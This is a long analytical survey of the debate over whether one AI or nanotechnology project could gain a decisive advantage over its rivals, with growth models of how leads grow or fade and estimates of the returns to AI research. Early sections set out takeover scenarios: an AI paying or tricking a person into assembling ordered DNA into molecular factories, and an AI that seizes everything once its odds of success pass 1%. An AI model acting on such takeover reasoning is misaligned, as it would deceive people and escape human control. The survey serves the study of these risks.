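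Eric Drexler added rivalry between states to the argument in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He warned that the first state with assemblers could build a decisive military force extremely quickly, and he wanted democracies to stay in the lead.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, classified strategies by how many people must cooperate for them to work. A unanimous strategy fails if anyone defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most people to cooperate, while a local strategy needs only one group with enough talent and money. Local strategies are usually the most practical, since raising a hundred million dollars is much easier than changing global politics.

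Yudkowsky argued that the technology determines which of the three could work, so nobody can choose freely among them. If one badly built AI can do only limited damage, a majority is enough. Researchers can learn from each other's successes, and the law can punish careless developers. If any AI could destroy the world at any time, however many good ones already existed, only unanimity would help, and Yudkowsky thought people would then be doomed. He compared this to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs must eventually turn up.

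The third possibility is a "first-mover effect", in which the future depends mainly on the first mind to pass some threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself. A single careful group could then save everyone, but it would have to succeed on its first attempt, before anybody else built an AI to a lower standard. Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in machine intelligence were the most likely outcome, but said a plan should not leave people worse off if the jumps never came.

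His main example of a first mover was the human species. Chimpanzees are close relatives with similar brains, yet humans passed a few thresholds slightly earlier and ended up with all the technology. The example shows that a small difference in ability can have enormous consequences. It is weaker evidence about rival companies, because a company that falls behind can hire the leader's engineers and read its research papers, while chimpanzees had no similar way to catch up.

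Yudkowsky described how a very fast AI might turn ability into power by getting machinery of its own. It would work out how to design proteins, order the matching DNA from laboratories by email, and have someone it had paid or tricked mix the deliveries. The mixture would form a crude molecular factory, which the AI would use to build better ones. He guessed that this might take about a week. At a million times human speed, a week would give the AI more than 19,000 years to think. The extra thinking time would not, however, speed up the deliveries or guarantee that an untested protein worked. AI systems have since become very good at predicting protein structures, but no molecular factories have followed, so predicting structures was at most one of several hard steps.

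Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) concentrated on the gap between the leader and the next project. As KatjaGrace summarised the chapter, the gap in ability depends on how fast the leader rises as well as how early it starts. If the leader is six months ahead and takes two weeks to rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it, it will finish before its rival begins. If the rise takes ten years, the two will be rising together for nearly all of that time. If the rise takes an intermediate length of time, the rival may have begun its own when the leader finishes, but it could still be far weaker if progress speeds up along the way. Bostrom thought leads of a few months to a few years were normal, judging by earlier technology races.

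He also argued that a rival who watched the leader closely might need months to switch to the leader's approach. A reader in KatjaGrace's group asked why a government that had the leader's code could not just run it. Another reader answered that the code might be written for different computers, and that the rival might take some time to accept that its own approach was losing. These obstacles could delay a rival, but they would hardly protect a leader for long if its rise took years.

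Bostrom then asked whether the leader would use its advantage to form a singleton. Human conspirators are averse to risk, as described earlier, and they also have to worry about each other. If sixty people in a group of a hundred seize power from the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty might then exclude the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five might exclude the last fifteen. Each of the original hundred therefore has a reason to keep to the existing rules. Bostrom pointed out that a single unified AI would not have this problem, though this holds only as long as all its copies keep the same goals. He also expected that a large enough technical lead would let the leader take over with little effort or harm. A leader that could disarm every other country without hurting anyone would be far more tempted than the United States was in 1945.

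### Could a project do without the rest of the world?

The economist Robin Hanson debated these claims with Yudkowsky on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI's sudden rise in capability through self-improvement.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to enter the market only when its costs are low enough to take over most industries. For a real example of such a plan, he turned to the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have had such a head start in so important a technology, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s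 and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are not enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have taken over the world, but he blamed the team's dependence on everyone else. It bought its computers and electricity, and nearly all the progress it relied on came from outside. If a group produces 1% of the progress it uses, making the group 50% more productive speeds up its progress by only 0.5%. A group that produces all the progress it uses would speed up by 50%, and could use the extra progress to become more productive again. His case for a decisive lead therefore depends on how much of its supply chain and research a project can bring in-house.

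In *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky applied this to the subject of Friedman's chapter. A molecular factory that can build solar cells and copies of itself needs no suppliers. Suppose a hundred groups are working on self-copying machines and one succeeds a week before the rest. Yudkowsky cited an estimate that some replicators could spread across the Earth in two days, so a week's lead might seem more than enough.

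Yudkowsky then gave two reasons why it might not be. The winner would still need weapons or some other means of governing, and these take a lot of design work. Machines also become self-copying gradually. A factory might make 25% of its own parts, then 50%, 90% and 99%, while still needing one expensive computer chip from outside. By the time one country had a fully self-copying factory, its rivals would probably have factories nearly as good, as well as nuclear missiles. He was therefore willing to believe that nanotechnology could arrive without giving anyone a sudden military advantage.

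Friedman's story avoids the first difficulty, because his organisations design their weapons before anybody has an assembler. But Yudkowsky also thought that Drexler was too optimistic about debugging, because he assumed that any part that fails does so visibly, at once and without side effects. If Yudkowsky was right, a library of weapon designs that nobody had built or tested could take much longer than a week to get working.

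Yudkowsky expected more trouble once computers could do research. In his example, several countries that already have molecular manufacturing are trying to make computer copies of human researchers. One succeeds a day before the others. The copies run at 10,000 times human speed, so in an hour they do about a year's work, much of it on improving themselves. If that gets them to 100,000 times human speed, they do more than ten years' work in the next hour. The country could publish its methods, but it would have to trust that no other country was hiding a trick that would make that rival's copies even faster.

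The example works only if very fast computers are available before the first working copies. Yudkowsky accepted that the first copies would give no special advantage if slow computers limited them to a hundredth of human speed. A project's chance of pulling far ahead of its rivals can therefore depend on the order in which technologies arrive, which no single developer controls.

### Small innovations and the gains from trade

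Hanson answered with *Dreams of Autarky*, an essay he had first written in 1999. He argued that people who write about the future imagine autarky, or self-sufficiency, too often, perhaps because human minds evolved in small tribes that made nearly everything they needed. A colony under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier to keep self-sufficient than one in space, but hardly anyone wants to build those. People grow rich by specialising and trading. Small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but small groups that trade are also improving and remain far ahead.

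Yudkowsky replied that nanotechnology gives unusually strong reasons to automate, because it involves an enormous number of operations and no human workers have to walk around inside the machine. He added that a typical computer does its calculations on its own processors, even though sending information elsewhere costs almost nothing. Hanson agreed that automation would increase, but said that production need not become local, because different groups could automate different stages and ship the parts between them. Computing has since moved some way towards Hanson's view, as people now send much of their hardest work to specialised chips in distant data centres.

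The two also disagreed about what makes a mind capable. Hanson sided with Douglas Lenat, who had built Eurisko, a program that revised its own rules, and concluded that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little. In his next project, Cyc, Lenat tried to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. If capable AI needs a huge stock of knowledge, developers who share theirs should beat anyone who starts alone. Yudkowsky thought Cyc had hardly any real knowledge of the world. He believed that intelligence depended mostly on architecture, the basic design that allows a mind to learn, and that good architecture came from a few deep insights. A small team could have those insights first and keep them secret.

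Hanson made fun of this idea in *Is the City-ularity Near?* (2010). Land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how people have organised themselves there, and nobody fully understands why the city works so well. Yet no one fears that a genius will discover the theory of cities, build a vastly better city and use the profits to conquer the world. Cities work because people get thousands of details right, and Hanson thought the same was true of minds. His comparison is weaker because a developer can often test a thousand versions of a program cheaply, which a planner cannot do with a city.

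Yudkowsky also doubted that AIs could share what they learned. Two systems with different designs might both learn to recognise an apple, but store the idea in forms as different as two languages. In *Shared AI Wins*, Hanson answered that new technologies usually begin with many incompatible designs, such as steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes, but that most makers later settle on common standards and can use each other's improvements.

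But a leader that can trade may not want to. Hanson expected firms to seek profits and come to depend on each other. In her notes on Bostrom's chapter, KatjaGrace suggested that someone who invented writing would probably do better to share it than to keep it for a private programme of self-improvement. Yudkowsky thought that an AI with a large enough lead would choose differently. In his example, trading is worth 10 to the AI and taking everything is worth 1,000. If a failed attempt is worth nothing, an AI that cares only about the average result would try to take over whenever it had more than a 1% chance of success.

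### Whether expecting a war creates one

Hanson also objected to the argument's effect on people who believe it. In *Total Tech Wars*, he wrote that any new technology can look like a fight to the death. Each side decides that the other wants total victory, so it refuses to share anything and puts every resource into winning. If enough people expect such a war, they will have one, whatever the technology is like. He added that governments had wasted a lot of money on technology races, partly because they overestimated the advantage of being first.

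Yudkowsky answered that a technology can be winner-take-all even if nobody wants a war, and described three possibilities. Progress might be so smooth that no one can take over even if everybody keeps their work secret. It might be steep enough for a leader to pull away if projects keep secrets, but not if they share. Or it might contain cliffs, where a single discovery could let one project take over, however freely everyone had shared before. Only in the second case can people's expectations decide the outcome. Yudkowsky placed nanotechnology in the second case and AI in the third.

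Hanson replied that to call AI more winner-take-all than any earlier technology, Yudkowsky needed "a damn good additional argument", and that he had not yet heard one. The cliffs were the weakest part of Yudkowsky's case, since he inferred them from a few unusual events, such as the origin of human intelligence. But he had identified a real limit to Hanson's objection, which is that calmer talk can prevent an unnecessary race but cannot remove any cliffs that a dangerous technology has.

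People have since made the kind of appeal that worried Hanson. The chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" in *Situational Awareness* argues that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that the free world's survival is at stake in the race. A Chinese official who believed the same thing would have strong reason to race harder.

Yudkowsky was also less troubled than Hanson by the idea of a single winner. In *Singletons Rule OK*, he argued that a world of many independent powers would waste enormous resources on defence, and that nobody in it could stop a sadist from torturing the minds in a private computer. He wanted some rules to hold everywhere. If no AI could rise fast enough to impose them, he would try to get them through something like a constitution under majority control. Hanson did not rule out a good singleton, but he feared the war that might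 be needed to create it. He warned that announcing such a plan could provoke serious conflict, especially if the project was wrong about how easily it would win.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less on this than they seemed to. Hanson said that if he accepted Yudkowsky's assumptions, he might well join his side. He also distinguished the danger that a project's owners would treat the losers badly from the danger that its AI would rebel against its owners. To address the first danger, he suggested that competing projects buy shares in each other, so that the losers would gain something from the winner's success. Yudkowsky said without hesitation that his main concern was the second. Shares in the winning project would be worthless if its owners lost control of the AI.

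### Christiano's case for gradual change

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepts that AI could transform the world quickly but doubts that one small group would leave everyone else behind. In a guest contribution to KatjaGrace's reading group, he argued that a small group with better technology normally still progresses more slowly than the rest of the world combined. It usually sells or leases its technology, which is worth more when more people use it. In wartime a group may prefer secrecy, but then allies share technology until only a few large factions are left.

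Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the world. This would be the equivalent of spending $10 trillion, roughly an eighth of world output at the time. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely. One reader objected that the team would not need to match the whole economy if it could defeat the main armies or steal what others produced. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that governments were more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than to let it rob them.

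Christiano allowed for an exception. If the ability to do AI research suddenly became by far the most valuable thing in the world, a company's share of the world's resources might jump from 0.01% to 90%. For this to happen, almost everybody would have to have misjudged the value of that ability beforehand, which he considered not too likely.

Paul Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. His main reason was that developers usually build a worse version of something before they build a good one. If a powerful AI would earn enormous profits, a slightly weaker one should earn large profits too, so investors would have funded it earlier. By the time anybody had an AI capable of taking over, the rest of the world would have systems nearly as strong.

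Yudkowsky had already given a reason to doubt this in 2008, when he pointed out that investors often leave large opportunities alone. Warren Buffett earned unusually high returns for decades, but other investors did not put enough money into his company to bring those returns down to the average. When the two men discussed *Takeoff Speeds* in writing in 2021, Yudkowsky added that regulation and other obstacles could keep AI from changing the economy much before a very powerful system appeared, so output might not double over a four-year period first. He also returned to human evolution, in which fairly steady changes to the brain eventually produced a species that could go to the Moon.

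Christiano answered the evolutionary example by arguing that natural selection had not been selecting for the ability to produce technology. Chimpanzees are bad at it partly for that reason, so a modest change in selection pressure could bring large gains. AI developers have always aimed at useful abilities, so they should already have made most of the easy gains. This is a good reason not to expect a jump as large as the one from chimpanzees to humans. It does not exclude smaller jumps, and how small a jump must be to leave the competition open depends on how quickly rivals could follow.

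### What remains if one premise fails

None of these critics bases his argument on denying that a system could improve itself. If that premise alone were false, a decisive lead would be less of a danger, but the danger would remain. Friedman's organisation wins without a self-improving mind because its factories multiply and its weapons are already designed.

Christiano mainly disputes the claim that improvement feeds on itself so abruptly that one project gets far ahead of everyone else. Hanson doubts it too, since he finds it hard to believe in an AI that doubles its abilities in an hour. But slow growth would not by itself preserve competition if the leader could keep its gains. Kokotajlo's essay for AI Impacts shows why with a simple model. Suppose a leading project makes ten discoveries a month and keeps them secret, while nine rivals each make eight and publish them. Each rival can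 use the 72 published discoveries, and the leader can use 82. The leader pulls further ahead every month while making only about an eighth of all the discoveries. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project could gain a decisive lead at 30% or more, even if the future unfolds as gradually as Christiano expects. In this model, the rivals could fix this by sharing only with each other, which would give them 72 discoveries a month to the leader's ten. Kokotajlo doubted that they would manage it, because he thought AI research was harder to share through a coalition than ordinary goods were.

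Hanson's strongest objection is to the claim that the gains stay with one project. If only that claim is false, AI still improves explosively, but in many places at once. This is the most favorable scenario for pluralism, though the weakest-link problem remains. Yudkowsky added that several AIs with no concern for human beings could reach a compromise and divide up the world. Competition between the AIs would then preserve none of the benefits people wanted from having several solutions.

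Several people have questioned the step from ability to power. Yudkowsky himself doubted it for early nanotechnology, because rivals would already have nuclear weapons while the leader still had to design its own weapons. Christiano expected governments to seize the assets of a company that grew too strong. Katja Grace pointed out that an AI could be more capable than the rest of humanity without being a single actor, if its maker had sold copies to thousands of customers with different aims. If this step alone fails, the leader has the best technology but cannot forbid anyone else's, so the other defences could still be tried. The leader could still gain that power later as it kept improving.

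Hanson also questioned whether the leader would act in time. Yudkowsky had said that his argument would still hold if an AI took two years to rise instead of a week. Hanson replied that if outsiders noticed it after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping such a project secret for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard of. Bostrom's reasons for human hesitation also apply here, since owners who distrust each other or fear the consequences may never use their lead. If the rest of the argument is true, though, a hesitant leader's rivals are safe only if it doesn't change its mind before they catch up.

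## How a small difference in timing grows

Whether rivals can catch a leader before it acts depends partly on how much its head start is worth. A one-month lead could mean that one project's technology is 6% better than another's, or a hundred times better. One equation covers the main possibilities:

dx/dt = *k*·*x*^*p*

Here *x* is the capability of the leader's technology, *t* is time, and dx/dt is the speed at which capability rises. The constant *k* scales that speed, and the exponent *p* determines how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. If *p* is 0, present capability has no effect, and every month brings the same gain. If *p* is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of progress, and if *p* is 2, doubling capability quadruples it.

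Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, but *d* months later. The rival always stays *d* months behind, but the advantage this gives the leader changes. The ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's is *x*(*t*)/*x*(*t* − *d*), which is the factor by which the leader improved during the last *d* months. The advantage from a one-month lead is therefore the leader's improvement over the past month.

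### Shrinking, constant and growing leads

If *p* is below 1, the ratio shrinks towards 1. For example, if *p* = ½ and both projects start from almost nothing, capability grows with the square of time. Two months after it starts, a leader with a one-month lead is four times as capable as its rival. After a year it is 1.19 times as capable, and after five years 1.03 times. The absolute difference still grows in this example, from 3 units at two months to 119 at five years. This could matter if a fixed surplus of weapons were enough to win.

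If *p* is exactly 1, growth is exponential and the ratio stays at 2^(*d*/doubling time). For example, if a technology doubles every year, a leader with a one-month head start stays about 6% ahead.

In Friedman's assembler story, the number of assemblers grows exponentially. If the forty doublings fill the whole week, each takes 4.2 hours. A rival who starts a day late is 5.7 doublings behind, so the leader has about 52 times as many assemblers. If the rival starts only an hour late, the leader has about 1.2 times as many. Both ratios stay constant as the assemblers keep doubling. A day is a large lead here because it is several times as long as the doubling time. If assemblers doubled every 18 months, a day's lead would put the leader ahead by only about a tenth of 1%.

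If *p* is above 1, the growth rate itself keeps rising, and the equation gives an infinite capability at a definite date, *T*. For *p* = 2, the ratio of leader to rival is

(*T* + *d* − *t*)/(*T* − *t*).

With a one-month lead, the ratio is 1.08 when twelve months remain before *T*, 2 when one month remains, and 11 when a tenth of a month (about three days) remains. The rival stays one month behind throughout. For other powers above 1, the ratio is the same fraction raised to the power 1/(*p* − 1), and it also grows without limit as *T* approaches.

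### How a ceiling limits the lead

Growth must slow before *T*, and the simplest way to model this is with a ceiling. Suppose again that *p* = 2 and the lead is one month, but that capability cannot rise above 120 times its level twelve months before *T*. The leader reaches the ceiling about three days before *T*, when it is 11 times as capable as its rival. It then stops improving, and the rival catches up a month later. The leader is more than ten times as capable for only about three days.

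If the ceiling is ten times as high, the ratio peaks at 101, and the leader stays more than ten times ahead for about a month. Raising the ceiling further hardly lengthens this period, because the rival is still only a month behind. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to stop the rival during that month.

A low ceiling may therefore keep the leader from ever getting far enough ahead to win. If the ceiling is high, the leader gains a large advantage, but only for about as long as its original lead.

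### How spillover changes the race

So far the rival has learned nothing from the leader. Now suppose it does its own research in the same way but also receives some of the leader's advances. Let *r* be the rival's capability as a share of the leader's, so that 0.5 means half as capable. Let *s* be the rate of spillover, measured as the share of the remaining gap that it would close each month. With *p* = 2, the rival's share changes at the speed

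dr/dt = (1 − *r*)(*s* − *k*·*x*·*r*).

The first bracket is positive as long as the rival is behind, so the second, in which *k*·*x* is the leader's growth rate, determines whether the gap closes. If the rival is at half the leader's level and spillover is 10% a month, the gap closes as long as the leader grows by less than 20% a month. The leader passes that rate five months before *T*. If the rival is still at half the leader's level then, it starts to lose ground, even though it copies as well as before.

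The table shows the ratio of the leader's capability to its rival's if the leader begins one month ahead, with twelve months remaining before *T*. It is an illustration, since nobody has measured these values or shown that AI follows this equation.

| Time remaining before *T* | No spillover | Spillover of 0.1 a month | Spillover of 0.5 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
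| 1 month | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.004 |
| 3 days | 11 | 3.5 | 1.02 |
| 7 hours | 101 | 25 | 1.2 |

With fast spillover, the rival has almost caught up before the steepest growth begins, so that growth has little difference to multiply. Secrecy therefore works best early. If the leader cuts off all spillover one month before *T*, its advantage three days before *T* is 4.0 instead of 3.5 in the slow case, and 1.04 instead of 1.02 in the fast case. If it had done so from the start, its advantage would have been 11.

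The economist Li Gan used a similar rule to study a pause in AI development in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). Gan's follower does its own research and also closes about 11% of the gap each month by copying, though capability is measured on a different scale from the one used here. Gan assumed that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped, taking both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, these figures imply that the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's advances. Catching up takes longer than six months because there is less to copy as the gap closes.

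A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up. Even the original follower's catch-up time would fall to 5.7 months by the end of a two-year pause, because its computing power would keep growing. The figures are illustrative, but they show that the time needed to close a six-month lead depends on how much the follower can do alone.

### Estimates for AI research

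Whether the leader in AI pulls away therefore depends largely on whether *p* is above 1. Researchers usually estimate a related number, the returns to research effort, which is how many times software doubles in performance each time the total research effort put into it doubles.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains the idea with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two such researchers, and each later doubling in efficiency doubles the number of researchers again. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about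 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. Each doubling takes more papers than the last in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed.

If AI does all the research and the computers stay the same, the power *p* equals 2 − 1/*r*, where *r* is the returns. When *r* is 1, *p* is also 1, and a lead stays constant. The table shows *p* for the estimates of *r* that Forethought collected, most of which come from the research group Epoch.

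| Field | Returns to research effort | Power *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 | 1.38 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | 1.71 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | 1.75 |

Most of these estimates are above the threshold, but they are very uncertain. For image recognition, which Forethought considered the most relevant of Epoch's estimates, the range was 0.8 to 2.4, so leads could either shrink or grow. The estimate for algorithms in general is especially rough, because it compares a typical rate of improvement with growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. None of the estimates gives a *p* as high as 2, so the earlier examples are steeper than this evidence supports.

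Forethought then allowed for progress that the estimates leave out, such as new abilities and better ways of using a finished model, and arrived at a best guess of about 1 to 4. But researchers' computing power grew over the periods the data cover, so Forethought lowered its guess to about 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware. That range corresponds to a *p* from 0 to 1.5, which is compatible with both a lead that fades and one that grows without limit.

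A one-month lead over a rival produces a much larger gap in capability with returns of 3 than with returns of 0.7. Suppose the leader's first doubling takes a month. With returns of 3, each later doubling takes 37% less time than the one before, so the leader completes five in about 73 days and is then about ten times as capable as the rival. With returns of 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, so five take about 300 days, and the leader is then only about 1.2 times as capable as the rival.

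More recent estimates are somewhat narrower. Chan, Winter and colleagues, a group that includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, reviewed the evidence in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They cite work by Ho and Whitfill that puts the central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If returns stayed at that level after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about 1.5 years. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, so a rival five weeks behind would be as far back as a rival a year behind is now.

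### Bottlenecks that could slow the leader

Limited computing power is one of several things that could keep a small lead from growing, because AI researchers need it to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examined data from four leading AI firms between 2014 and 2024. In its main model, extra researchers could largely make up for a shortage of computing power. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, they could hardly make up for it. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on the model, about whether software could improve explosively on fixed hardware.

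Forethought saw some ways around the shortage. More efficient software lets each experiment use less computing power, and researchers can sometimes predict the results of large experiments from small ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of its model GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Chan and colleagues found the evidence mixed, because small experiments may reveal little about what works at much larger scales. If the shortage does slow progress, a head start in software will matter less, and whoever has the most chips will have the advantage.

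Tasks that only people can do may also slow AI progress. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), research speeds up as the same computers run more AI work and as people have to do a smaller share of the tasks. As technology advances, the weaker of these two effects determines whether progress explodes. If people must still do a tenth of the work and nothing can proceed without it, research can become at most ten times as fast, however many AIs work on it.

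A system can also get better at its job without getting better at improving its successors. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving systems, makes this distinction. An AI that becomes excellent at medical diagnosis might earn its owner a fortune, but it would not make the next AI arrive sooner unless the owner spent the money on research.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the whole economy and gets a more explosive result. The model includes two feedback loops. Advances in one field of research help the others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating only 5% of the work in other sectors made growth diverge within six years. Because this route depends on many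 industries and less on software alone, a single company would find it harder to keep the gains to itself than to keep a better algorithm secret.

### The time needed for each round

The equation treats progress as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds. One system helps to build a second, which must be ready before it can help to build a third. The philosopher Toby Ord called the length of a round the generation time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he proved that capability can become infinite by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit before that date.

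Ord illustrated this with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, the faster computers let them achieve the next doubling in one year, the one after in six months, and so on, so that they finish infinitely many doublings in four years. But if each round of improvement takes at least a week, they can complete at most 208 rounds in that time, and the total improvement is finite however much each round adds. Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is very likely. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, but that improves only a small part of the system. Training a better model can take months, and developing new chip-making machines can take decades.

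This removes the date *T*, but the lead still grows. Suppose capability grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on. Ord uses this pattern as an example of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. A rival who stays one month behind still falls further behind in capability every month, and after ten months the leader is twice as capable.

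Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. Progress starts at the speed of human research and accelerates as AI shortens each round of improvement. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth becomes a much faster exponential, and it eventually flattens out near a ceiling. In an invented example, each round adds 10% and the rounds shrink from 30 days to one day. A 30-day lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of 1.1 at first. This rises to about 17 when the rounds reach their minimum length and stays there until the leader approaches the ceiling. The leader's advantage therefore depends on how short the rounds become as well as on whether growth is explosive in the mathematical sense.

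A steady speed-up can also make a small lead more valuable. In another of Ord's examples, AI makes the leader's research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, so the leader makes as much progress in a month as it would in ten months at the human pace.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* reaches a similar conclusion about the length of the rounds. Its central quantity, the reproduction number, is above 1 once progress passes the self-amplifying threshold described earlier. Adding researchers or computers makes a small advantage grow faster only up to a limit, at which the advantage is multiplied by the reproduction number once per development cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and six-month cycles, a 1% advantage would take more than six years to become roughly 10%. Shortening the cycle to one month would reduce that to about 13 months.

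### Closed laboratories, open sharing and rival blocs

The same paper, by Mikhail Burtsev, gives dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many kinds of work, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning much greater ability on the same tasks. It places AGI halfway between present ability and a fixed ceiling, and ASI 80% of the way up. Without any self-improvement, AGI arrives in 2050 and ASI 72 years later. The AGI date roughly follows surveys of experts, but the position of ASI and the strength of the feedback are assumptions.

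As the feedback gets stronger, the time between AGI and ASI shrinks much more than the time until AGI. The weakest feedback that Burtsev tried brings AGI forward by less than three years and leaves 53 years between AGI and ASI. The strongest brings AGI forward by almost 20 years and leaves about five and a half months. In the first case, a rival one year behind would matter almost as much as the leader, but in the second, the leader would have ASI before its rival had AGI.

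Burtsev also compared three ways of organising AI research, each with three actors. In the first, closed laboratories keep most of their advances to themselves, and the leader starts exactly at the threshold for self-amplifying progress. In the second, no actor could reach that threshold alone, but the actors share enough of their advances to pass it as a group. In the third, rival blocs put more effort into research but share advances more slowly and unevenly. The table shows when the first actor reaches each threshold, in years after 2026.

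| Arrangement | Research effort | Delay before an advance speeds up research | First AGI | First ASI | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.40 | 16.53 | 6.13 |
| Open sharing | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.75 | 12.58 | 2.82 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 year | 8.97 | 13.42 | 4.45 |

All the parameters are illustrative. The three arrangements differ in effort, delay and strength of feedback, so the table does not isolate the effect of openness. If open sharing gave the group less of a boost in the model, the order could be reversed.

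Still, the comparison shows a real drawback of spillover. In the earlier example, spillover helped only the rival. Here the rival's improvements also flow back to the leader, so sharing makes everyone faster. The actors may stay closer together, which is good for pluralism, but they have less time to test their defences before much more capable systems arrive. In Burtsev's example, the time between AGI and ASI is less than half as long with open sharing as with closed laboratories.

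### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A lead in AI could also become a lead in the wider economy. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether a country could become dominant by growing faster, without attacking anyone. The essay, which Forethought describes as speculative, argues that once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country could turn its output into more workers, which would produce more output and then still more workers.

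If each economy's growth rate depends on its own size, being larger gives an economy the same kind of advantage as starting earlier. Suppose *p* = 2 and one economy produces 60% of world output while another produces 40%. If the first reaches its date *T* in ten years, the second would reach its own in 15. The first begins 1.5 times as large as the second. It is twice as large after five years and six times as large after nine. Just over a month before the tenth year ends, it is 51 times as large and produces 98% of the total.

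The United States produces about 25% of world output. If all the other countries traded with each other, they would form a bloc with 75% and outgrow the United States. A country or alliance would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought thinks AI might bring the United States to that level. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a comparable rise would give the United States about 70%. Together, the United States and its allies already produce more than half.

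The leader would also lose a lot by cutting off trade, since no country can make advanced chips alone. In Forethought's example, every country's output falls to a third of its previous level. A leader that began with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and it would recover quickly if its economy doubled at least once a year. Threatening to cut off trade might be enough to win it favourable terms.

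Forethought found spillover a much stronger objection. Countries that are behind can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Most factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping foreign businesses build new machines, including robots that build more robots. Stopping this would require a large, coordinated effort against the interests of many of the leader's own companies. Forethought thinks an alliance of democracies might do this to authoritarian countries, or a small group might do it after seizing power.

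A reader of the LessWrong version, *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, expected spillover to fall sharply once AI systems did the research inside a data centre, because no human employee would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. The reader thought a country with a head start of years could then outgrow the world, and that months might be enough, provided nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. The spillover equation supports part of this. Late secrecy preserves an existing gap, but it cannot create a large one if leaks have already brought the rivals within a few days of the leader.

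Even a successful leader's advantage might be temporary, because other countries could catch up once its technology reached its limits, as in the example with a ceiling. Forethought describes how a leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took most of the rest while it was ahead could keep a larger economy even after everyone had the same technology. If countries could claim such resources only in proportion to their output, however, claiming them would preserve an existing advantage without increasing it.

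A single company would have to grow much faster. The world has about $400 trillion of productive machinery, buildings and other physical capital. In Forethought's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months before a competitor catches up. If its capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion and overtake everyone else. But Forethought estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI, and at that rate the company would have less than $2 trillion after nine months. Forethought later added that faster doubling was more plausible if a software explosion came first. The company's government would also have to not intervene.

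### What the equations cannot settle

A better measurement of *p* today would not show what *p* will be later, because a new method could raise the returns and a shortage of chips or data could lower them. Ord points out that whether growth diverges depends on the whole path, so results over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Existing measurements also cannot reliably distinguish a *p* of 0.95, at which the leader's advantage slowly fades, from a *p* of 1.05, at which it eventually grows without limit.

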